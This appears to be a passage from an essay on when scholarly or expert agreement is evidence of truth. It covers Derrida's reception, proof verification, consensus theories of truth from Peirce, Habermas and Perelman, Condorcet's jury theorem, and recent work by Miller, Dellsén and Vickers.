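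Michèle Lamont, also a sociologist, asked in *How to Become a Dominant French Philosopher* (1987) how Jacques Derrida's work had gained legitimacy in two countries as different as France and the United States. Derrida was a French philosopher famous for *deconstruction*, a way of reading that looks for places where a text undermines the distinctions it relies on. Lamont used "legitimacy" to mean that people in a field could no longer ignore the work, which does not require them to believe it.

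In France, where the number of academic philosophers was shrinking, Derrida aimed at a larger cultured public. These readers valued his work as a status symbol and as a new, sophisticated way to deal with the politics of the late 1960s. In the United States, he and a group of prestigious literary critics adapted his theory to questions critics were already asking, and spread it through literature departments and professional journals. It helped that American readers were discovering several other French thinkers at the same time. Lamont contends that interpretive theories gain legitimacy by fitting their surroundings in this way, rather than from their intrinsic value.

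Many philosophers in the English-speaking world never accepted Derrida. Attridge (2018) recalls in *Jacques Derrida* that when Cambridge considered Derrida for an honorary degree in 1992, eighteen philosophers from nine countries wrote to *The Times* to oppose it, dismissing his work as "tricks and gimmicks". The university held a vote and gave him the degree.

Lamont's account does not show that Derrida was wrong, since true theories also need journals, allies and a receptive public. But her explanation does not depend on whether he was right. If a theory with worse arguments but the same style, allies and timing would have spread as far, the spread is no evidence for the arguments. A study of one career can't show that it would have, because that requires a comparison with rival theories that had similar advantages. Still, Derrida's success in France and the United States does not amount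 to two independent confirmations, because the American critics took up an adapted theory for their own purposes and so were not confirming what French readers had accepted.

### Haufe on caring what colleagues think

The philosopher Chris Haufe gives scholarly communities far more credit in *Do the Humanities Create Knowledge?* (2023). He anticipates the objection that influence does not show truth, citing Aristotle's physics, which was "enormously influential; still wrong". He answers that science also depends on what a community accepts. He starts from the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientific facts are claims that a scientific community has scrutinized and accepted as facts. Haufe adds, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that scientists learn what proper scrutiny is from *exemplars*, model pieces of work that they study in training, and seldom from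 explicit rules.

In his chapter *What Would the Community Think?* (2023), he argues that the sciences produce knowledge because scientists belong to conservative cultures whose members care overwhelmingly about what the community thinks, and not necessarily because they do experiments or measure things precisely. He says scholars in the humanities can produce knowledge in the same way if they have enough in common. A *canon*, a small set of works that everyone in the field knows, gives them their exemplars.

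Haufe calls the result *disciplinary knowledge*, knowledge of the norms by which members of a discipline judge what is valuable. Most of it is tacit, and he compares it to a speaker's grasp of grammar. English speakers can tell that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to state the rule, and linguists work out the rule by trying sentences that break it.

Caring what colleagues think can't be enough to produce knowledge, because it passes on their standards whether or not those standards are good. To convince other chemists, a chemist needs a reaction that also works in their laboratories. Learned physicians in medieval Europe also shared a canon, with Galen near its centre, and cared about one another's approval, but they went on bleeding feverish patients for centuries. Although they did not know how to cure a fever, they had disciplinary knowledge by Haufe's definition, since they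 knew the norms of Galenic medicine very well.

Haufe's comparison with grammar shows where his argument is stronger. Speakers' judgements are good evidence about English grammar because the grammar is largely a matter of what speakers find acceptable. Haufe thinks that the humanities have a similar subject. In a note for Marshal Zeringue's blog, *Chris Haufe's "Do the Humanities Create Knowledge?"* (2024), he writes that scholars look for patterns across classic works to grasp how the communities who studied those works conceived of properties such as elegance and beauty. He argues that endless debate doesn't show that there are no facts at issue, since people can know things that they struggle to put into words. Trained readers' shared judgements may well be good evidence of what those readers value, but they are poor evidence of what causes neurosis, which doesn't depend on anyone's values.

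Haufe also thinks that much of the present-day humanities falls short of his model. He argues that where scholars agree on few substantive claims, their interest in a question is a poor guide to its importance. Davis's theory helps explain why. In a field with many shared and well-tested claims, a surprising result conflicts with something others rely on, so they have good reason to look into it. In a field divided into separate schools, a thesis may surprise one school and bore another, and nobody has to change their work if it is right. Haufe's point is persuasive for research that is supposed to accumulate, but less so for criticism that aims to help readers see one poem better, where an interesting remark may be enough.

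He also notes that the retraction rate in the humanities is holding steady at around 0%. That rate is hard to interpret, because scientific journals also retract well under 1% of papers, often for faked data or serious data errors, and most articles on Kant or Blake contain no data. When a philosopher publishes a bad argument, someone may publish a reply. The low rate matters more for its effect on later work, because a journal attaches a retraction notice to the paper itself, whereas a reader may build on an old article without ever seeing the reply that refuted it.

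### Theorems that people use

Mathematicians usually agree eventually on whether a proof works, so their history shows how well use exposes mistakes. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. They cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, of which only a tiny fraction become widely believed. A mathematician first explains a proof to colleagues, then circulates a draft, then sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalize it, and use it as a *lemma*, a step towards proving something else. They trust it more if no contradiction follows, and more again if engineers use the equations to build bridges that stand. Mathematicians may also find new proofs, as they have more than fifty times for the law of quadratic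 reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers. A new proof supports a theorem better than a new endorsement does, because it can reach the theorem by a separate route.

De Millo and colleagues knew that this process is slow and fallible. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither team could find a mistake in the other's, though both had good reason to look for one. A third team then produced another proof, which supported the American result.

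Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, recalled in *Univalent Foundations* (2014) that from 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their research. None of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the mistake himself only in 1999 or 2000, when he lectured on the paper and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He thought others had missed it because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles correct ones.

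Reusing this lemma might have exposed it as false, because a false lemma can lead to false theorems. But Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, so the success of the later work supported only the weaker lemma, not the one he had published.

Another of Voevodsky's mistakes lasted longer. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that Carlos Simpson challenged in 1998 with an apparent counterexample. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in his own argument, and Voevodsky stayed sure of the theorem until 2013. Other researchers doubted the theorem and did not use it, but none publicly pressed the challenge. After Simpson's paper, published objections gave little sign of trouble, but the absence of later work that relied on the theorem was a warning.

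Even specialists often have to take a proof on trust. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he gave up on fully understanding some of his field's main results, and that people sometimes have to trust a proof's authors and other readers. If most of those readers also relied on trust, their endorsements add little support.

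A *proof assistant* removes much of this problem. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows by fixed rules. Nobody has to endorse, cite or use the theorem first. Grayson (2018) notes that the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had gaps, and that a proof assistant verified a proof in 2005. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that formal verification of computer programs would fail because no one could read or discuss the results, so people would have to believe them blindly or not at all. For theorems, at least, confidence does not require such discussion. It does require trust in the checking program, and reuse is good evidence that the program is reliable, because mathematicians run the same small core of code on a great many proofs and a fault could show up in any of them.

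Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* for a machine-checked proof that OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive the difficulty of many other problems, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Each derivation gave researchers another way to refute the hypothesis, by finding a fast enough algorithm for the problem in question. The hypothesis still went unrefuted for 27 years because a refutation was possible but very hard to find.

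Philosophers can use proof assistants too, but only to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used such software on Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. They verified that the conclusion follows from Dana Scott's amended version of the premises, and used an automated prover to show that Gödel's original premises contradict one another.

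A reader can also check a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had verified every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, which Fortnow could not give. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

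## Can agreement make a claim true?

Mathematicians' agreement on Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem did not make the proof valid. Still, several philosophers have explained truth, or the validity of some kinds of claim, in terms of agreement. They meant the agreement people would reach under far better conditions than real scholars have.

### The opinion investigators would finally share

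In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce (1878) reached his definition of truth from a rule about meaning, which is that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that few other substances will scratch it. He then applied the rule to the word "real". An easy definition is that a thing is real if its features do not depend on what anyone thinks they are. But Peirce thought the only effect of real things is to cause beliefs, so he still had to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones.

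Peirce based his answer on how scientists come to agree. One scientist may measure the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third with apparatus on earth. Their first results may differ, but they converge as each scientist improves the method. Peirce concluded that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever that opinion is about. By "fated" he meant only "sure to happen".

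This seems to make reality depend on what people think. Peirce replied that it does not depend on what any finite number of people think. He argued that humanity might accept an arbitrary claim until it died out, and the claim would still be false, because a later species that investigated properly would reject it. In one manuscript he also wrote that a person who reasons will regard most people's opinions with "contemptuous indifference" and can expect some unanimity only among the few who are informed.

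Peirce had more trouble with facts that people have forgotten for ever, such as the contents of lost ancient books. If nobody can find out what a lost play said, investigators will never settle on an answer, and his definition seems to imply that there is no truth about it. Peirce answered that we can never be sure a question is beyond investigation, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. That is a reason for hope, but further research cannot recover a text that has left no trace. His definition works better in the conditional form he later came to favour, in which the truth is what investigators would agree on if they could take the inquiry far enough.

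Peirce did not think that free discussion alone would lead people to this final opinion. *The Fixation of Belief* (Peirce, 1877) compares four ways of settling a question. People can cling to what they already believe, accept what a church or state forces on them, talk freely and adopt whatever they find "agreeable to reason", or use the method of science. Peirce thought free talk far more respectable than force but a manifest failure, and his main example was metaphysics. Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, while Kepler preferred a scheme of nested geometrical solids. The doctrine that people only act selfishly was widely accepted as the only reasonable theory, although Peirce said it rested on no fact in the world.

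Inquiry of this kind becomes "something similar to the development of taste", and taste follows fashion. People who agree may do so because of their upbringing. Peirce therefore wanted a method in which something "upon which our thinking has no effect" determines what people believe. In another manuscript, he wrote that investigators' final conclusion "ultimately depends entirely upon the observations".

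This is a serious warning for philosophers and literary critics, who mostly rely on free discussion. But the constraint need not come from observation. In mathematics, for example, Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system that was there whether or not anyone liked it. On Peirce's view, a consensus in philosophy or criticism deserves trust only to the extent that a constraint of this kind, rather than shared preference, produced it.

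### Agreement without pressure

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) argued that when people tell each other something in ordinary conversation, they implicitly claim that it is true, that it is right to say it, and that they mean it. A listener can check whether the speaker means it by watching what the speaker does. But if the listener challenges either of the other two claims, the two people have to move to what Habermas called *discourse*, an exchange of reasons whose only purpose is to settle whether the claim deserves acceptance.

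The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the rules he proposed for an ideal discussion. Anyone who can speak and act may take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them. If everyone followed these rules, only the "unforced force of the better argument" could sway anyone. Real discussions rarely meet this standard, and nobody can be certain that one has.

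In the early 1970s Habermas seems to have defined truth in terms of agreement. An older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes him as saying that what makes a proposition true is "the potential assent of all others". Beckermann, in *Die realistischen Voraussetzungen der Konsenstheorie von J. Habermas*, soon objected that the theory was plausible only because it relied on unstated assumptions about a world independent of the discussion.

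Newton's mechanics shows why a theory of this kind needs such assumptions. Physicists in 1800 would probably have been wrong about it even after a perfectly fair discussion, because discussion does not supply evidence that nobody had collected. Habermas could say that the discussion must go on indefinitely and take in all future evidence. According to Ueda's *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* (2020), the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer objected that beliefs which only an ideal discussion could justify are not knowledge that humans can have. Habermas accepted the criticism in 1999 and held that truth "transcends justification".

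Commentators disagree about how far he retreated. The older Stanford entry presents him as a realist who holds that the world, not ideal consensus, makes a statement true. Ueda thinks he still held a consensus theory, on which a statement is true only if people actually agree that it is justified and their agreement captures the world reliably. But agreement could not make a statement true without the second condition. The first condition is too strong if taken literally, because it would mean that no statement is true until somebody has discussed it.

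Habermas did not retreat in the same way about morality. He wrote in *Communicative Ethics* (1998) that rational acceptability "merely points to the truth" of a factual statement but "makes a constructive contribution" to the validity of a moral norm. On his account, a norm is valid if everyone concerned could freely accept the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if it were generally followed. Suppose that a town's landlords all approve of a rule that lets them evict tenants without notice. Their approval does not make the rule valid, because the tenants could not freely accept it. The rule would still be invalid if the tenants gave in for fear of something worse, since Habermas required people to accept a norm because the reasons for it convince them. A bargain between self-interested parties does not meet this requirement.

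Habermas's argument for this principle is weak. He tried to derive it from the rules of discourse, but according to the current Stanford entry, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works. He later presented the principle as a hypothesis. He also insisted that people must actually hold the discussion, not just imagine it, although some of those affected, such as a patient in a coma, cannot join in. According to the philosopher Krassimir Stojanov, a norm's rightness goes beyond any actual, local justification, because there are always more people whose perspectives the discussion has to include. A community can therefore agree on a norm and still be wrong by Habermas's standard.

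### An audience of all reasonable people

In *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958, the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his collaborator Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca ask what makes an argument good when it is not a proof. They answer that arguments aim at "securing the adherence" of an audience, so their strength depends on who the audience is. While a proof in geometry is valid whoever reads it, an argument for a new tax has to start from something its listeners already accept.

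Perelman had trained as a lawyer and took legal reasoning as his model. Judges have to reach a verdict without mathematical proof or universal agreement, and they have to give reasons that the parties, the higher courts and the public could accept. A judge who follows precedent needs less justification than one who departs from it. Perelman thought the same was true of argument generally, so that what people already accept stands until someone gives a reason to change it. Acceptance therefore settles who has to argue next, but it does not show that the accepted view is right.

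A speaker can win over a party meeting with premises that only party members believe, but Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought that philosophers try to persuade a *universal audience* of all reasonable and competent people. Philosophers don't expect everyone to actually agree, because "only a small minority will ever read their works" (quoted in *Perelman's Universal Audience Between Norms and Facts*, 2002). But they think that anyone who understood their reasons would have to agree.

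Nobody can poll the universal audience, so speakers have to imagine it from their own ideas of what a normal, reasonable person believes. A philosopher who claims its assent may therefore be saying little more than "this argument seems good to me." The idea is still useful because it makes writers ask which of their premises an outsider would reject. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca were explaining what makes an argument strong, and did not need to hold that assent makes its conclusion true.

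None of these theories allows scholars to infer that a claim is true simply because their colleagues accept it. Peirce would ask whether the investigation had gone far enough, and Habermas whether anyone had been silenced. Perelman would ask whether reasonable people outside the field would accept the premises. Even someone who defines truth as ideal agreement can treat actual agreement at most as evidence of what people would accept under better conditions, and has to ask how good that evidence is.

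### Do the reasons come first?

The most familiar objection to these theories is that everyone could agree and be wrong. Peirce and Habermas accepted this about actual agreement, so a critic has to argue that ideal investigators could be wrong too, perhaps because the decisive evidence has been lost. A defender can reply that ideal investigators would by definition have all the evidence and make no mistakes. But making no mistakes includes believing nothing false, so this definition uses the idea of truth to explain truth.

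Another objection goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Astronomers agree that the earth goes round the sun because they have seen the evidence. The earth's motion explains the evidence, which in turn explains the agreement, so the agreement cannot be what makes the claim true.

Miller finds a similar consequence in some accounts of scientific consensus. The historian Naomi Oreskes defends the consensus on climate change by pointing to the theory's merits, such as its successful predictions and its support from different types of evidence. Miller observes that by this reasoning the theory would be just as credible if only a minority of scientists held it, so the consensus itself adds no reason to believe it. That seems right for a climate scientist who has weighed all the evidence,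 but other people may still learn from the consensus that such evidence exists.

Habermas has a better reply in the case of morality. A critic may say that slavery is wrong because of what it does to enslaved people, and that their refusal to agree to it adds nothing to that explanation. Habermas could answer that what slavery does to them is their reason for refusing, and that requiring everyone's agreement means no one else may decide how much that reason counts. Agreement is then part of what makes a rule fair, not merely a sign that it is fair. But people still need reasons for agreeing or refusing, and those reasons can't all be about what others accept, or nobody would have anything to start from.

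Nicholas Rescher objected to making consensus the aim of inquiry. In *Pluralism: Against the Demand for Consensus* (1993), he argued that people reason from different experiences, so equally rational people can reach different conclusions, and each should follow the evidence they have. He also thought that the value of agreement depends entirely on what people agree on and why, and that people can live together without it because they can put up with a common arrangement while still disagreeing.

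Peirce called the settlement of opinion "the sole end of inquiry", which seems to leave him open to this objection. However, he wanted a settlement that would last. He admitted that massacring dissenters had been very effective at settling opinion in a country, but argued that doubts return when people notice that other nations and ages have believed otherwise. He thought researchers who base their beliefs on the facts will eventually agree, even if none of them aims to.

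This does not answer Rescher's point about rational disagreement, and philosophers of science are divided on it. Miller reports that Longino, who wants inquiry to strive for consensus, accepts that rational people may disagree permanently if their background assumptions are incompatible. Philip Kitcher denies this, while Daniel Andler thinks such disagreement is normal. If equally rational critics could disagree forever about whether Blake's tiger is evil, then by Peirce's definition there would be no truth on that question, because no opinion would be fated to win.

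Aiming for consensus can also waste effort. The philosopher Miriam Solomon studied the conferences at which the US National Institutes of Health gathered experts to agree on medical questions. She argues that such a conference is too early when the evidence is insufficient and unnecessary once it is clear, and that the organizers usually missed the short period in between. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that these conferences can answer policy questions that research alone does not address. John Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest that scientists aim instead to agree that they have debated a theory adequately, which dissenters could accept without giving up their dissent. This seems a more reasonable aim than unanimity, though Miller notes that it remains to be seen how realistic it is.

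### Could everyone be wrong?

Sometimes, though, actual agreement does make a claim true, such as the claim that dollar bills are money. One test is whether the whole community could be mistaken about the claim. If it could, acceptance is at best evidence that the claim is true, but otherwise acceptance helps make it true.

This is a better test than asking what would follow if everybody changed their minds. If all the customers of a sound bank come to believe that it is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it may well fail. Their belief changes the facts by causing a run on the bank, but their agreement alone does not make the claim true. They could all have agreed and still been mistaken, for instance if the government had stepped in to guarantee their deposits.

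A kind of banknote is money because people accept it as money, so they cannot all be mistaken about that. They can still all be mistaken about whether a particular note is genuine, since a forgery may never be detected, or about whether the central bank will exchange their notes for gold. H. L. A. Hart thought that the most basic rule of a legal system also exists because officials accept it, and Stanley Fish gave communities of readers a comparable role in deciding what counts as a good reading.

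Whether acceptance can make a *moral principle* right depends on the kind of acceptance. Aristotle defended slavery, and few free Greeks of his time are known to have opposed it. Most people now think those Greeks were mistaken, and anyone who agrees must deny that actual acceptance makes a principle right. A relativist can insist that slavery was right in Athens while Athenians accepted it, but then an Athenian who condemned it was wrong. Habermas would object that the slaves were not consulted. He held that a norm could not be invalid if everyone concerned could freely accept it for good reasons, whereas a moral realist thinks that even those people could be mistaken. The test cannot settle this dispute, but on either view the unanimity of a real community is only evidence that a principle is right.

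Everyone can be wrong about a historical date. Historians long put the eruption that buried Pompeii on 24 August in the year 79, the date given in manuscripts of a letter by Pliny the Younger. In 2018 archaeologists at Pompeii found a charcoal inscription dated 17 October, and many now think the eruption came later that month. Others reply that the inscription has no year and may be from an earlier one. If the October date is right, everyone who accepted the August date was wrong, and they would still have been wrong if the inscription had never been found. The year's number, however, is right only by convention. The monk who devised the numbering in the sixth century meant to count from the birth of Jesus, and the year is still 79 even though he was probably several years out.

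## When is agreement evidence of truth?

Historians agreed on an August date for the eruption at Pompeii because they relied on the same letter, so their agreement added little to the letter's evidence. If they had drawn the date from a hundred unrelated sources, their agreement would have been hard to explain unless the date was right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about how strongly agreement supports a claim when everyone judges separately.

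### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and that n is odd, so they cannot tie. Each has the same probability p of being right. Their votes are also independent, which means that one person's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of the voters are, and the probability of this is

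P = Σ [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k is the number of voters who are right and runs from (n + 1)/2 up to n. The part in square brackets counts the different sets of k voters who could be the ones who are right.

If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such people, the majority is right over 99.9% of the time. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more people makes it even less likely to be right. A larger group is therefore more reliable only if its members are right more often than not.

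Real judges read the same books and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlation* measures this on a scale from 0, when their judgements are independent, to 1, when they are all right or all wrong together. A common approximation treats n judges with correlation r as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 101 judges count as 101 ÷ 21, or about five. The majority of five independent judges is right about 59% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. Adding more judges barely helps, because with this correlation the formula never gives more than five.

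The shortcut is only an approximation, because the majority's accuracy also depends on how the correlation arises. If the 101 judges think for themselves on four questions out of five, and on the fifth all repeat the answer of one adviser who is also right 55% of the time, their correlation is 0.2 and their majority is right about 79% of the time. If instead each judge separately has a 45% chance of copying the adviser on every question, the correlation is again 0.2, but the copiers almost always decide the vote, so the majority is right only as often as the adviser, 55% of the time.

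Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions. But Miller notes that in a real case it is hard to know whether the judges are independent enough and whether each is right more than half the time. An outsider who could measure the experts' accuracy would often already know the answers and not need the experts.

### What best explains a consensus?

Tucker proposed to get round this difficulty by asking what best explains the agreement. He argued that shared knowledge is the best explanation if the group is large, nobody coerced its members, and they have nothing else in common that could account for their agreement, such as an ideology or a financial interest. Soviet biologists' agreement on Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity fails this test, because those who rejected it risked being sent to the Gulag. Tucker compared his requirement of variety to a controlled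 experiment, because if the people who agree differ in every other respect, only their shared knowledge can explain their agreement.

Tucker, a philosopher of history, applied this idea to historians in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004). Historians of different nations, religions and politics agree on a great deal about the past, and he thought the best explanation was that they had inferred it from evidence. Where the evidence is thin, they divide into schools. For example, historians now agree that the Donation of Constantine, a document in which a Roman emperor supposedly gave the pope power over the western empire, is a forgery. Lorenzo Valla argued in 1440 that its Latin did not fit the fourth century. Protestants had a motive to call it a forgery, but Catholics had a motive to defend it, so the agreement of Catholic historians is stronger evidence.

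Miller objects that people can have different reasons for making the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, although a bacterium causes most of them. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to look for a cure, since they were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. No single bias united these people, yet they all favoured the same false view, and in 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to try to change their minds. (Other routes to false agreement need no bias at all, as models of how opinions spread have shown.)

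Tucker could reply that a few doctors always dissented, so this was not a consensus in his strict sense. But complete agreement is rare even when people know the answer. If 100 experts each have a 95% chance of accepting a true claim, all of them will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time.

Miller kept Tucker's idea of looking for the best explanation of a consensus but changed the conditions. In Miller's account, a consensus may result from a lucky guess or from a shared error or deception, or experts may only pretend to agree for some other purpose. Knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions make these alternatives unlikely, and each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

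The experts must *share standards*, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Delegates at a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo reached a consensus partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings, according to a study that Miller cites. Experts who share standards can still disagree about what a theory means. Physicists use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality, so their consensus covers only the mathematics and its predictions.

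Their consensus must also rest on *varied lines of evidence* that seem to agree. If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one instrument. Miller says "seem" because experts have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence, so whether the evidence really agrees is partly a matter of judgement.

Finally, the group must be *socially diverse*. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of studies, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. An outsider who learned that tobacco companies had paid for all the studies would stop trusting the consensus, however well the studies fitted together. Diversity also protects against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a medical trial guards against unknown differences between patients. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that strict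 rules for assessing evidence can provide this protection, and that too much diversity makes such rules harder to apply.

The condition that experts share standards is in tension with the condition that they be diverse, because people who have all learned the same standards will share any mistake in them, whatever their sex, nationality or employer. The standards may also contain value judgements. Miller's later book *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* discusses four studies in which researchers classified some of the same slides of rat liver differently, and so disagreed about how far dioxin causes cancer. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that in borderline cases a society that mainly fears cancer should call the tissue diseased, and one that mainly fears the cost of regulation should call it healthy. If so, experts may agree about a slide partly because they agree about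 which mistake would be worse.

These conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, Dellsén complains that laypeople would have to become amateur scientists to judge the variety of the evidence and amateur sociologists to judge the make-up of the community. He looks instead for signs of reliability in how many experts agree, which is easier to find out.

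### Why some dissent can help

Condorcet's 101 independent judges would practically never all agree. If they did, it would suggest that they were not independent, or that they were far better judges than anyone had thought. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues on similar grounds that a consensus with a few dissenters is often better evidence than complete agreement.

In his example, a layperson already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and then learns what the rest think. If they think for themselves, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true, and 10% if it is false. The layperson also allows a 1% chance of *groupthink*, in which nearly all of the 49 adopt the majority's opinion. Even if the theory is true, 49 independent experts would all accept it only about 0.6% of the time, so when all 100 agree, groupthink becomes a serious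 rival explanation, even though it was improbable at first. The evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 of the 100 accept it. Complete agreement supports it only about as well as agreement among 86 would.

The result depends on the experts being fairly fallible. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a true theory, all 49 would accept it about 61% of the time, so complete agreement would not be suspicious. Dellsén therefore excludes questions such as whether the earth is round, on which there is no longer any reason to think experts might be wrong. It also matters why the dissenters disagree. His main example is human-caused global warming. In a survey published in 2013, 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position on it endorsed it. A few dissenters who had weighed the evidence would suggest that their colleagues were free to do the same, but a few hired by an oil company would not be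 evidence of how the others had made up their minds.

Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that experts' agreement on a theory is more likely to have good evidence behind it if they disagree about many other theories in their field. Experts who agree on an unjustified theory probably agree too easily, so they will tend to agree on other theories as well. Dellsén limits this argument to questions with an answer that people could in principle discover, but the questions need not be empirical. So it could apply to mathematics, and it would apply to critics who agreed about Blake's tiger only if there is a fact about the tiger for them to find.

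### What does independence contribute?

According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's obedient followers agree with the guru whether or not the claim is true, so their agreement adds no support. Goldman concluded that experts must form their views at least partly independently for their agreement to add support.

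Dellsén tried to prove that, other things being equal, experts' agreement is more reliable when they are more independent of each other. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption. Less independent experts agree more often, and this extra agreement could be on true claims, false claims or both. Dellsén assumed that more and less independent experts are equally likely to agree on a true claim, which implies that all the extra agreement is on false claims.

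In an invented example, a claim has an even chance of being true. Independent experts would all accept it 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so their agreement raises its probability to 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.86. Suppose that less independent experts would also all accept it 30% of the time if it were true, but 15% of the time if it were false. Their agreement would raise the probability only to 0.67. But if they instead agreed more often when the claim was true, so that the figures were 40% and 5%, their agreement would raise it to 0.89. The mathematics of independence doesn't determine which assumption is right.

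Wright thinks independence is also valuable because it makes better use of what different people know. If one expert, Iris, accepts a claim just because her colleague Jill does, Iris's own knowledge goes unused. If Jill instead gives Iris an argument, and Iris tests it against things Jill does not know, their opinions will be correlated but also more reliable. Ten experts with identical training who never speak to one another, however, are only checking the same evidence ten times.

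Condorcet's theorem allows a rough estimate of this trade-off. By the shortcut, a correlation of 0.2 cuts the accuracy of a majority vote among 101 judges from 84% to about 59%. If the discussions that caused the correlation also raised each judge's accuracy from 55% to 70%, the majority's accuracy would return to about 84%. It is uncertain whether real discussion helps that much. Miller reports that Habermas cites psychological studies in which discussion led groups towards the truth, while Miriam Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite others in which it made groups more extreme. Solomon and Sunstein prefer to collect people's opinions before any discussion.

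Experts also have a reason to give up their independence. A scientist who finds that every competent colleague disagrees with her has probably made a mistake, so deferring to them is often sensible. But if all scientists reason this way, their agreement is weaker evidence for everyone else. Dellsén therefore thinks experts serve the public better by making up their own minds on questions in their field.

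### Vickers's 95% test

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a scientific claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would describe the claim as a scientific fact. Claims that fail this test may last too. The test does not consider the evidence or, apart from requiring diversity, how the experts reached agreement. Vickers says that no claim that passed it has ever been overturned, despite enormous opportunity for that to happen.

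He gives thirty examples, including that smoking causes cancer and that South America split from Africa between 120 and 160 million years ago. He words them so that scientists can later revise the details, such as how smoking causes cancer, without giving up the claims.

Critics have questioned most parts of Vickers' test, and the debate has continued in papers such as *Assessing Vickers' Plea for Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2025). The obvious counterexample is Newton's physics, which nineteenth-century physicists accepted almost without exception. Vickers answers that their community was not diverse enough, since about 99% of them were men and nearly all were wealthy, white and from a few Western countries. In the review *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Branch (2024) objects that the test calls for diverse perspectives, which Vickers never defines, and that Vickers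 would have to show that a community of men lacked them.

Vickers answered earlier critics of the diversity condition in *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?* (2023). He argued that he can make the condition as strict as he likes, because he claims only that whatever meets it will last. Branch grants this, but points out that a stricter condition makes the test less interesting. Vickers also suggested that a more diverse community might have been more cautious, and cited studies that found men to be more overconfident than women. These studies are weak support, since one of them was about people who trade shares. A more varied group of physicists would have had the same observations, nearly all of which fitted Newton's theory. There is also a risk that defenders will call a community insufficiently diverse whenever its consensus fails, in which case the lack of counterexamples would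 be partly due to how they define diversity.

In a talk at the University of Cambridge, Vickers added that scientists must have reached the consensus through genuine scientific activity, which rules out assumptions they have never examined. This answers the counterexample better, because most physicists before Einstein assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, but few had investigated whether this was true.

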